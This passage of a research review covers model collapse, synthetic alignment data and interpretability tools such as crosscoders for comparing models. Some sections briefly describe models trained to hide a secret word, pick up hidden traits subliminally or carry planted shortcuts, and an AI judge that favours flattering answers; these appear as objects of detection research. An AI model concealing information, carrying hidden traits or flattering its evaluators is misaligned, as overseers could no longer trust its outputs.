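|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 370 |
| 10 | 90% | 1 in 620 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 in 1.4 million |

After 100 generations the variance has fallen by less than two thirds, but the extreme cases have become nearly 4,000 times rarer.

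Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias in the estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability one. The expected variance stays constant across generations because a few runs have very large variance. A typical run with $n = 100$ has a little over a third of its original variance left after 100 generations.

The fitted mean also drifts away from the true mean, which is a separate failure from losing variety even when the two happen together. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat the process as a random walk, since each generation starts from the errors of the last. If the variance is known to be 1, every generation adds $1/n$ to the expected squared error of the mean. After 100 generations of 100 samples, the fitted mean is typically off by about one standard deviation. Schaeffer, Kazdan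 and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this drift, and not the lost variance, makes the total error grow without limit in Shumailov's Gaussian theorem.

### The dispute over mixing

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small open language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, trained the next generation on the continuations, and repeated the process. When they discarded the original text, later generations became worse at predicting real text. When they kept a random 10% of it, later generations became only slightly worse. In one example, the ninth generation continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

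The team generated these continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling at random. This method probably caused some of the narrowing.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that nobody deletes the old data after training a model. They compared replacing the data in each generation with adding the new data to everything that came before. For linear regression with $d$ inputs, $T$ new examples per generation and label noise $\sigma^2$, the error after $n$ generations is

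$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When data accumulate, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the first model's if each generation's data replace the previous data, and 1.63 times if the data accumulate. In small language models trained on children's stories, test loss also rose when data were replaced, and it stayed level or fell when they accumulated.

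Models can lose details even when their error is bounded. In the same study, a series of image models trained on an accumulating set of face pictures still produced varied faces, but no longer seemed to generate features such as glasses.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, replied with a less comforting result, also for linear regression. If a fixed share $p_2$ of the training data is synthetic, and the rule behind its labels differs from the true rule by an amount $c^2$, then with plenty of data

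$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p_2^2c^2$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$, $c^2 = 1$ and 10% synthetic data, the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples, and adding more data beyond that can't reduce the error by more than half. Giving the synthetic examples less weight shrinks the second term, but only a weight of zero removes it.

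These results are compatible because they make different assumptions and ask different questions.

| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in synthetic labels | random, from fitting finite samples | a fixed departure from the true rule |
| Share of original data | falls towards zero | stays fixed |
| What increases | the number of generations | the amount of data |
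| Result | error stays below 1.65 times the first model's | error stops falling at a floor |

Random errors in different generations partly cancel, but a systematic error repeats in every example. In the first paper, "collapse" means an error that grows without limit, while in the second it means an error that stops improving. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of collapse in the literature and described one case where two teams disagreed about whether the same graph showed it.

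The fixed error fits alignment data better. If an AI judge picks the flattering answer three quarters of the time, collecting more of its labels won't remove that bias. But Dohmatob and colleagues call any data synthetic if it comes from a different distribution than the test data, whether or not a human wrote it. By that definition, answers from contractors who don't think like the eventual users are synthetic too, and they produce the same kind of error floor.

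Neither language experiment on mixing included a condition with human-written data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in Gerstgrasser's experiment, and the open model Mixtral wrote them in Dohmatob's. Both teams compared a strong model's text with a weaker model's imitation of it. In Dohmatob's experiment, mixing in the imitation slowed the improvement from extra data, but the plateau was predicted rather than observed.

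### Conditions for avoiding collapse

Collapse can be avoided by keeping the original data or by generating more data in each generation. Xu and colleagues show that the second approach requires the sample to grow faster than linearly with the generation number if estimates are unbiased, and faster still if they are substantially biased. For example, doubling the sample each generation keeps the squared error of the Gaussian mean below $2/n$ for any number of generations, where $n$ is the original sample size. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, strengthens earlier results of this kind, which held on average over many runs, by showing that they hold for almost every run.

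Alignment data often comes from a model other than the one being trained, which affects whether the trained model collapses. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) draw a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. They count natural data and models that no longer change as stable sources. A model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model with no path back to a stable source. A student that learns only from a frozen teacher therefore doesn't collapse, even if it never sees a human-written example.

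This is only partly reassuring because a frozen teacher keeps errors from accumulating but still passes on its existing errors. The theory also assumes that every model started from data about the right population, and a teacher with a systematic preference of its own doesn't meet that assumption.

A third approach is to check the synthetic data before training on it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a verified subset worked much better than training on unverified synthetic data, and in some settings better than training on the full human-written set. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse repeated rounds of verification and training in linear regression. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. This filtering can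 improve the model at first by removing noise, but over many rounds the model converges to the verifier's central estimate. A stricter verifier changes how quickly the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

This can help or hurt, depending on where the model starts. If the true value is 0 and the verifier's estimates centre on 0.3, a model that starts at 1.0 improves as it moves to 0.3, while one that starts at 0.1 gets worse.

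Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by a verifier, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000. The extra knowledge came from the verifier. If a person does the checking, human judgment shapes the model even though no person wrote the data. An AI judge's biases shape it in the same way.

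### What carries over to alignment data

Random sampling does little harm in a single generation if the sample is reasonably large. With 10,000 examples, the Gaussian keeps 99.99% of its variance on average. A case that makes up one in 1,000 of the teacher's answers will almost certainly appear, but a one-in-10,000 case has a 37% chance of being absent.

How developers generate and filter the data can narrow what a model learns much faster than sampling error does. For example, setting the temperature below 1 makes a teacher favour its likely tokens more strongly. Suppose a teacher gives two options probabilities of 90% and 10%. At temperature 0.3, the second option's share drops to 0.07% in one generation, even without sampling error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that when each generation's data replaced the previous data, test loss rose faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0.

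Filtering also narrows the data. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 10% of the samples, and a judge accepts half of those answers but 90% of everything else. After one round, its share falls to 5.8%. After ten rounds of training and filtering, it is 0.03%. Chance alone would typically move a 10% share by about 0.3 percentage points in a sample of 10,000. Yi and colleagues describe earlier theory in which repeatedly selecting outputs by reward leaves only those with the highest reward, so the average reward reaches its maximum as diversity collapses.

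Alignment training is meant to cause some of this narrowing. For example, it should stop a model from giving bomb recipes on request. But a judge may remove unusual good answers along with the bad ones.

Pretraining partly protects against this narrowing. A model has learned from far more text than its alignment data contains, so an ability missing from 10,000 alignment examples doesn't necessarily disappear from its weights. But Shumailov's OPT model was also pretrained, and it still degraded over repeated fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues' more optimistic forecast assumes that pretraining datasets keep growing and retain their human text. An alignment dataset, by contrast, is small enough to discard and regenerate whenever a better teacher model becomes available, which is closer to replacing data than accumulating it.

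### Which features does a dataset activate?

Word counts and perplexity describe the text in a dataset. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, measure variety inside a model instead, with a score called feature activation coverage (FAC):

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activity of a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gives 65,536 features.
2. Have GPT-4o mini describe each feature from the ten passages that activate it most, and judge whether it matters for the task. For detecting toxic requests, a feature for questions about whom to rob is relevant. One that responds to the word "According" isn't.
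3. List the relevant features that a reference dataset activates at least once.
4. Calculate what share of that list the dataset under test also activates at least once.

On toxicity detection, this share correlated at 0.95 with the trained classifier's performance. Ordinary measures of variety in words, syntax and meaning correlated only weakly with improvement.

Li and colleagues then created new examples for the missing features. For each feature, they generated a few candidate texts, picked one that activated it strongly and one that activated it weakly, and showed a model this pair as a guide for writing more. Covering more of the missing features steadily improved the classifier, even with the number of new examples fixed at 200. Adding examples without covering more features helped much less. This is better evidence than the correlation because the team changed coverage deliberately.

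| Training data | Toxicity detection (area under precision–recall curve) | Reward modelling (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| full human-annotated dataset | 49.6 | 71.2 |
| best other synthesis method | 58.8 | 72.8 |
| examples aimed at missing features | 62.6 | 76.2 |

Synthetic data can evidently beat a human-annotated set on these tasks, but coverage probably can't explain the 13-point gap on toxicity. The reference list of toxicity features came from a 10% sample of the human-annotated collection. If the full human dataset includes that sample, as seems likely, it already covers every feature on the list. The targeted examples may instead have helped by expressing the features more clearly or more often.

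FAC can't show whether human data is broader than synthetic data. It measures how well one dataset covers the features of a reference dataset, so the reference always gets a perfect score. When the human dataset is the reference, a synthetic dataset could activate many relevant features that the human one lacks without raising its score.

### Narrower output, lost features or a different strategy

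A model can become narrower in three ways that are easy to confuse, and each can happen without the others.

| What has changed | Example |
|---|---|
| the output | The model opens every refusal with the same sentence but still refuses because of the harm. |
| the features | Nothing in the model's activity now distinguishes a pharmacist's question about overdoses from a poisoner's. |
| the strategy | The model still represents both harm and alarming words but now refuses because of the words. |

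The collapse experiments measure outputs and prediction errors. FAC is closer to the second row, but it measures which features the data activates in a model reading that data, not which features remain after training. Neither approach tests whether removing a feature from a trained model changes the model's decisions, so neither gives direct evidence about strategy.

Narrow data should affect strategy most when the missing cases are the ones that distinguish two strategies. For example, 200 of 10,000 training requests might be harmful but mildly worded, or harmless but alarmingly worded. Random sampling would almost never drop all 200, but a filter might if its judge mistook their unusual labels for errors. Refusing because of harm and refusing because of alarming words would then fit the remaining 9,800 equally well. FAC wouldn't detect the loss because it counts features one at a time,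 and the features for harm and for alarming words would each still appear in the data.

A narrow range of wording in the training data can also matter. In Kim and Kim's experiment, varying the wording of refusals reduced wrongful refusals, and this didn't require human writers.

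## What do comparisons of models' internal features show?

No published study seems to have compared the internal features of two models that differ only in whether people or another model produced their alignment data. In the closest comparisons, the models also differ in other ways, such as training method or task, and most of these comparisons use only model-generated data. They still show how much a model's features can change when the source of the data stays the same, and that the measuring tool caused several apparent differences.

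### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing. One could train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and compare the two lists of features. But each SAE numbers its features in its own order and may divide up concepts differently, so feature 500 in one list has no particular connection to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, describes both models with a single list. It works in three steps:

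1. Run the same text through models A and B, and record the activity of one layer in each, $h^A$ and $h^B$.
2. An encoder reads both and gives each feature $j$ a single activation $f_j \ge 0$, which is zero for most features on any given token.
3. Each feature has two decoder vectors, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. The crosscoder reconstructs model A's activity as $\hat h^A = \sum_j f_j d_j^A + b^A$, where $b^A$ is a constant vector, and does the same for model B.

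In its original form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat h^A\rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat h^B\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^A\rVert + \lVert d_j^B\rVert\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is a sparsity penalty. Each active feature adds to it in proportion to the feature's activation and the lengths of its decoder vectors, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight.

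The decoder-norm test then compares the two lengths:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^B\rVert - \lVert d_j^A\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A\rVert, \lVert d_j^B\rVert)}\right)$$

A feature scores 1 if it contributes nothing to model A, 0 if it contributes nothing to model B, and 0.5 if it contributes equally to both. If the feature's vector for B is twice as long as its vector for A, the score is 0.75. If model A were trained on human answers and model B on synthetic ones, a feature scoring above about 0.9 would be a candidate for something that only the synthetic data had taught.

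### When a shared feature looks unique

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the sparsity penalty can push a shared feature's score to 1.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature, whenever it is active, contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activity and 0.4 to the base model's, and that $\lambda = 1$. If the true contribution to a model is $a$ and the crosscoder reconstructs it as $p$, the loss is $(a-p)^2 + p$, which is lowest at $p = a - 0.5$, or at zero when $a$ is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore shrinks the chat model's contribution to 0.5 and the base model's to zero. The feature then scores 1, as if only the chat model had it, although its true contributions would give 0.8.

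In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two copies, one for each model. If both decoder vectors have length 1, a shared feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the sparsity penalty. Two separate copies also add 2, so merging them would not lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, pointing in exactly the same direction, in a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

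Their check, Latent Scaling, goes back to the original activity. For each supposedly chat-only feature, it finds the multiple of the chat model's reconstructed contribution that best fits each model's activity:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

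In the shrinkage example, the reconstructed chat contribution is 0.5. The best multiple is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the base model and 1.0/0.5 = 2 for the chat model, so the base-to-chat ratio is 0.8/2 = 0.4, the feature's true relative strength. A feature that belongs only to the chat model would have a ratio near zero. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled as chat-only failed this check.

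The proposed fix changes how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. A version called BatchTopK keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch. It does not penalize the length of decoder vectors, so there is no pressure to shrink a weak contribution to zero. Two copies of a feature also take up two of the limited activations, where a shared feature would take up one. Minder and colleagues found that most of the chat-only features from this version passed the check.

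To test whether the features mattered to the output, they then added the chat model's contribution for a set of features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the gap between its predictions and the real chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features with the highest scores closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the high-scoring half did about as well as the low-scoring half, or worse. A high score from an original crosscoder is therefore weak evidence of a feature's importance unless a further check supports it.

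The surviving features are specific enough to be useful. One is active when a user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?". Several features linked to refusal have different triggers. The one for stereotypes had an activation of 48 on a remark about disliking French people and zero on a question about building a bomb. A model's tendency to refuse may therefore depend on several features, and a set of training answers could strengthen some more than others.

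Even the improved crosscoder's features together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, compared with 78% over the first few tokens. In those full responses, the activity it failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. The crosscoder also can't show whether a feature is new to the chat model or an older one that now responds to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for comparing models trained on human and synthetic data, because two such models could both have a feature for harm and differ only in which requests activate it.

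*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. This design is better at finding features exclusive to one model and can compare models with different architectures, so in principle it could compare a student with a teacher from another model family. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an SAE can perform well after training on much less activation data than usual, but that a second SAE reliably learns the same features only with much more. Some features that seem to distinguish two models may therefore disappear if researchers retrain the tool.

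### Subtracting one model's activity from the other's

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), also led by Minder, describes the activation difference lens, which compares a model before and after fine-tuning without a dictionary of features. The method runs 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through both versions and records a middle layer's activations on the first five tokens of each passage. Subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaging over the passages gives one difference vector for each of the five positions.

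The researchers can interpret the vector in two ways. They can insert it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word it is given, and see which words the model predicts. They can also steer the model by adding the vector to its activity while it writes.

The results can be striking because the web text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. One Qwen2.5-7B student had learned a preference for cats from number sequences, as in the owl experiment. Its difference vector produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model with this vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee. Cloud and colleagues had found no reliable way to detect such a trait in the training text, so comparing activity can reveal one that a search of the data misses.

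To measure how much the vectors reveal, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models ranged from 1B to 32B parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had been trained on harmful advice, and others had learned to hide a secret word. A second model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broad subject identified (grade 2 or more) | Mostly correct details (grade 4 or more) |
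|---|---|---|
| difference vectors and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| difference vectors only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no vectors | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. The team tested this in three models by replacing the activity along the difference vector with the original model's activity. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the vector was interfering with predictions of ordinary text.

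This explanation also accounts for the method's main limit, which is that more varied training data leaves weaker traces. Adding 4,000 samples of ordinary text to 40,000 samples about a false fact weakened the traces substantially, and when the two amounts were equal, the agent's average grade did not rise above 2. In a 1B Llama model, adding 4,000 samples removed the traces, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace even without added text.

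Most alignment datasets are broad, so the lens may reveal little when used to compare a model trained on human answers with one trained on synthetic answers. Anything it did reveal would probably be common to nearly all the answers, such as their length or layout. A strategy that operates only on certain prompts, such as refusing when a request contains an alarming word, might not show up in the average activity on unrelated text.

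*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) combines the two approaches with a crosscoder built for narrow fine-tuning. The crosscoder identified harmful-advice training and synthetic documents about as well as the difference lens did, without using an agent to question the model. The lens did better on subliminal learning, where the preference is diffuse and depends on context.

Differently trained models also write different text, which activates different features. Human and synthetic answers differ so much in style that a difference between the texts could show up in a crosscoder as a difference between the models. In 2024 Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the changed weights. They start with an SAE trained on the original model, then retrain it on the new data, on the new model, or on one after the other, and track how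 each feature changes at each step. They presented the work as preliminary.

### What a teacher's reasoning adds

Distilled reasoning models are the clearest example of what a teacher's text can add to a student. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) compared Qwen models of three sizes with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The base and distilled models shared most features. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for noticing a possible mistake, often at the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation.

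Baek and Tegmark removed features that were often active at words such as "wait", "therefore" and "however", choosing those with longer decoder vectors in the distilled model. The distilled model then became much less likely to produce these words, while the base model barely changed. Part of this difference comes from how they chose the features. Removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector, so choosing features with longer vectors in the distilled model guaranteed a larger subtraction there.

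Steering gave better evidence. Adding one feature's vector made the distilled model deliberate at extreme length over "What is 5-1?", while adding another made it reach a conclusion quickly. The same approach failed to make the base model correct itself more often. So distillation apparently gave the distilled model internal features that control a habit of its teacher, rather than only teaching it to copy a word.

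Human data might have produced similar features. Textbook solutions rarely contain "wait, let me check", but a transcript of a person thinking aloud might. The study compared each distilled model only with its base model, so it can't separate the effect of training on text written by a model from the effect of training on long written reasoning. The study also used the original sparsity penalty, which makes the exact number of unique features unreliable.

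### Copying a teacher or learning from one's own answers

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing comparison in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained two copies of the same base model on 47,000 maths problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, with the incorrect ones removed. The other wrote its own solutions and learned by reinforcement learning (RL) from whether the final answer was right. Neither copy learned from human-written solutions.

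| Model | Maths (MATH500) | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 26.0% | 20.1% | 78.5% |
| after SFT on the teacher's solutions | 68.4% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| after RL | 77.0% | 50.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| after SFT on the teacher's solutions | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| after RL | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

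A crosscoder for each pair of base and trained models showed that the two shared most features. But SFT produced many features almost exclusive to the trained model and left others almost exclusive to the base model, while RL produced few of either. The team also ranked the most distinctive features at five points during training. Many of the top 50 under SFT appeared early and stayed, while the top 50 under RL changed almost completely between points until near the end of training.

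To compare all three models at once, Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder that gives each feature one decoder vector per model, then calculated each model's share of the vectors' total length. The result was the same, and it agrees with *RL's Razor*, where the RL model's internal activity stayed much closer to the starting model's than the SFT model's did.

Several things besides who wrote the solutions could explain the contrast. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of a solution, while RL rewards only the final answer. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times higher, and Wu and colleagues found that lowering the rate removed nearly all the damage from training on human solutions. The crosscoder used the sparsity penalty that exaggerates uniqueness, so some features that look new after SFT may be old ones whose strength changed. Training another copy with SFT on its own correct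 solutions would show how much of the difference comes from the writer.

The team then tested the effect of changing features directly. For each of five question-answering tasks, they took the questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model. Fifty features met this condition on every task for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions. Making the features strongly active in the base models, which had failed all of those questions, led them to answer 12.5% to 56% of them correctly.

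These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the base model had got every one of these questions wrong and any change to its answers could only improve its score. Random guessing would score 25% on OpenBookQA, where each question has four options. With the features amplified, Qwen3-4B scored 36% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.5%. Similarly, the RL model started with every question right, so switching features off could only lower its score. Shi and colleagues didn't report what happens when the same number of random features is changed, so the experiment shows that the chosen features affect the answers but not that they hold a general skill.

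The claim that RL generalises better also looks weaker in the detailed results. Qwen3-4B scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA before training, about what guessing among five options would give. Part of its later gain may come from learning to answer such questions in the expected way. Qwen2.5-7B could already do that, and RL didn't improve its score.

Self-distillation also seems to change a model's activity less than ordinary SFT does. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), the model's activity for entities kept out of the training data drifted by about 11% under SFT and 5% under self-distillation, where 0% means no change in direction. A drift of about 5% appeared in every condition, and the study attributes it to learning the task's format.

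### Similar activity can hide different features

A drift of a few percent may not be small, because the same change can look large or small depending on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks and compared each with the original using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. Chopra compared both the models' raw activity and the features that a fixed SAE, trained on the original model, found in that activity. The table gives the results for a late layer.

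| Task | Similarity of activity | Similarity of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| maths word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A likely reason for the gap is that a large component common to all inputs dominates the raw activity. Suppose the activity is (10, 1, 0) before training and (10, 0, 1) after. The cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99. Subtracting the common 10 leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Similarly, a model trained on human answers and one trained on synthetic answers could look nearly identical by an overall measure but represent the same request quite differently.

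However, the SAE comparison may exaggerate the change. The SAE sets each feature to zero below a threshold, so a tiny shift in activity can switch it off. Chopra didn't test how much the features would change after a random shift of the same size. Part of the drop from 0.96 to 0.56 could therefore come from the SAE's sensitivity to small shifts, particularly since it was trained only on the original model.

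Chopra also concluded that safety training changes earlier layers than other training does, but the evidence is weak. The conclusion rests on a count of 30 features that switched on or off in an early layer and 10 in a late one. The method collected exactly ten features for each unusual direction of change it found, so these counts show only that it found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

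Each of Chopra's models learned a different task, and the tool-calling model trained on 50 examples while the others trained on 2,000. The comparison therefore can't show whether it matters who wrote the answers.

### The same AI labels, different internal changes

With preference data, the internal effects of training can differ even when all the labels come from the same source. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three small models with six methods, all on versions of UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. Besides DPO, the methods were:

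- SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss
- KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad
- PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning

The team then trained probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones using each model's activity at the last token. The table gives the results for two of the models and their average scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning.

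| Method | Llama 3.2 3B score | Qwen3 4B score | Learning rate | Probe accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.33 | 7.35 | – | – |
| KTO | 6.31 | 7.28 | 5e-7 | higher |
| GRPO | 6.36 | 7.35 | 1e-6 | higher |
| PPO | 6.23 | 7.37 | 3e-6 | about the same |
| SimPO | 6.62 | 7.33 | 5e-7 | about the same |
| DPO | 6.45 | 7.39 | 5e-7 | lower |
| ORPO | 2.12 | 5.41 | 5e-6 | lower |

For Qwen, KTO and DPO gave scores within 0.11 points of each other, but preferences became easier to decode with the probe after KTO and harder after DPO. Two training methods can therefore produce similar scores but opposite internal changes, even when the labels come from the same model. A comparison of human and AI labels would need to use the same training method for both, because the method alone could cause such a difference.

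Crosscoder results suggested that the methods also altered features differently. Many shared features pointed in new directions after DPO, while many were weaker after ORPO, though the pattern varied between models. The team also chose a different strongly active feature for each model family and tracked it through training. ORPO weakened the features chosen for Llama and Qwen, but the one chosen for the third model, SmolLM3 3B, kept its strength.

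Some of these differences may come from the training settings. Learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten, and ORPO, which badly damaged Llama and Qwen, had the highest. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to its heavier weighting of bad answers, but their listed settings weight good and bad answers equally. They trained their SAEs on only 200,000 tokens, which is very few if features must activate often to be reproducible.

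The probe results are also weaker evidence about a model's judgment than they seem. The probe tests for GPT-4's preferences. If it does worse after training, the model may have lost information about what makes an answer good, or may represent it in a form that a simple probe can't read. The team describes the work as diagnostic and didn't test whether removing the preference information would change what the models write.

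### When two models are too similar to separate

The most discouraging result for a future comparison of human and AI labels comes from two closely related models. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further with SimPO. SimPO raised the model's rating from LMArena's users by 20 points, or 15 after an adjustment for style. In maths, the adjustment turned a 10-point gain into a 12-point loss.

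A direct crosscoder between the two models found no features unique to either, even with the improved BatchTopK method. Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each model separately with the pretrained Gemma and found 113 features unique to the original chat model and 92 unique to the SimPO version. Another model sorted both sets into categories. From the shares in each category, they concluded that SimPO had increased safety features by 32.8% and instruction-following features by 151.7%, and reduced features for managing hallucinations by 68.5%.

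These percentages rest on very few features. Safety features rose from 16.07% to 21.35% of the total, which matches 18 of 112 categorised features in the original and 19 of 89 in the SimPO version, so the reported increase comes from one extra feature and a smaller total. The rise in instruction-following fits a doubling, possibly from one feature to two, and the fall in hallucination management fits a drop from four to one. Since the two lists come from separately trained crosscoders, differences this small could easily come from how the crosscoders were trained.

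The paper describes SimPO as absorbing human preferences, but its description of the experiment doesn't specify whether people or a model labelled the pairs. Even if it did, we could learn little from the experiment about the effect of the labels' source, because it compares a model with an extra round of preference training to the same model without it, and includes no version trained on labels from another source.

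Two models that differ only in who labelled their preference data might be even harder to tell apart. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, AI judges agreed with people on about 70% of pairs, so most of the training labels would be the same. Even if a crosscoder found no features unique to either model, the models could still differ in how strongly each feature affects a decision, which the decoder-norm test doesn't measure.

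## Which tests could show that the data source changed the strategy?

Researchers need models that differ only in their data source to show that the source changed how strongly a feature affects a decision. Released models also differ in prompts, training methods and much more, so researchers would have to train their own.

### A matched experiment

Researchers could start with one pretrained model and 10,000 prompts, some of which call for a refusal. People would write one set of answers, and three models from different developers would each write another. Two more models would each reword the human answers as faithfully as possible. The researchers would then fine-tune copies of the pretrained model on each of the six sets, using the same five random seeds for every set. A seed fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples.

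*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a precedent for this kind of matching. It compares OLMo 2 models trained on particular documents with control models that weren't, after both went through post-training with the same data, data order, settings and seeds. About 90% of the documents' average effect was still measurable after DPO, but the effects of individual documents correlated only 0.34 with their earlier values. Averages over many prompts are therefore probably safer to compare than single prompts.

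| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| the same prompts in every set, and any prompt dropped from one set dropped from all | differences in subject matter or in who selected the examples |
| answers of similar length to each prompt | effects of brevity |
| the same number of examples | effects of more training |
| several teachers, none built on the student's base model | one teacher's habits, and traits that pass only between models with shared weights |
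| human answers reworded by models | confusing what people say with how they say it |
| a separately tuned learning rate for each set | a setting that happens to suit one source |
| several seeds | chance differences between runs |
| an extra set with a planted shortcut | tests too weak to find anything |

The reworded answers separate the effect of a person's content from the effect of a model's wording. The test needs more than one rewording model, because Tang and Yen saw opposite effects on a student model depending on which model reworded the answers.

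The planted shortcut checks whether the tests can detect a difference, since a finding of "no difference" means little if they can't. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted several traits in a realistic training pipeline. To plant a fondness for goblins, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated test questions. For a study of refusals, Kim and Kim's method of adding a stock refusal wherever a keyword appears would be better, since the tests should then find that the model relies on the keyword.

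Preference labels need their own comparison. Each stage of training starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single sequence can't separate the effects of its stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the matched experiment, two separate DPO runs would start from each fine-tuned copy, one using human labels and the other using AI labels on the same pairs of answers. This would show whether the effect of the labels depends on whether humans or a model wrote the SFT answers.

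A second group of people should label the pairs. Human annotators often disagree, so models trained on two human groups' labels would also differ somewhat. A difference between the human-trained and AI-trained models is evidence that AI labeling matters only if it is larger than the difference between the two human-trained models.

### How large a difference has to be

Suppose all the copies refuse equally often, and the researchers remove the alarming-word direction and measure how many percentage points the refusal rate falls. The numbers below are invented.

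| Training answers | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
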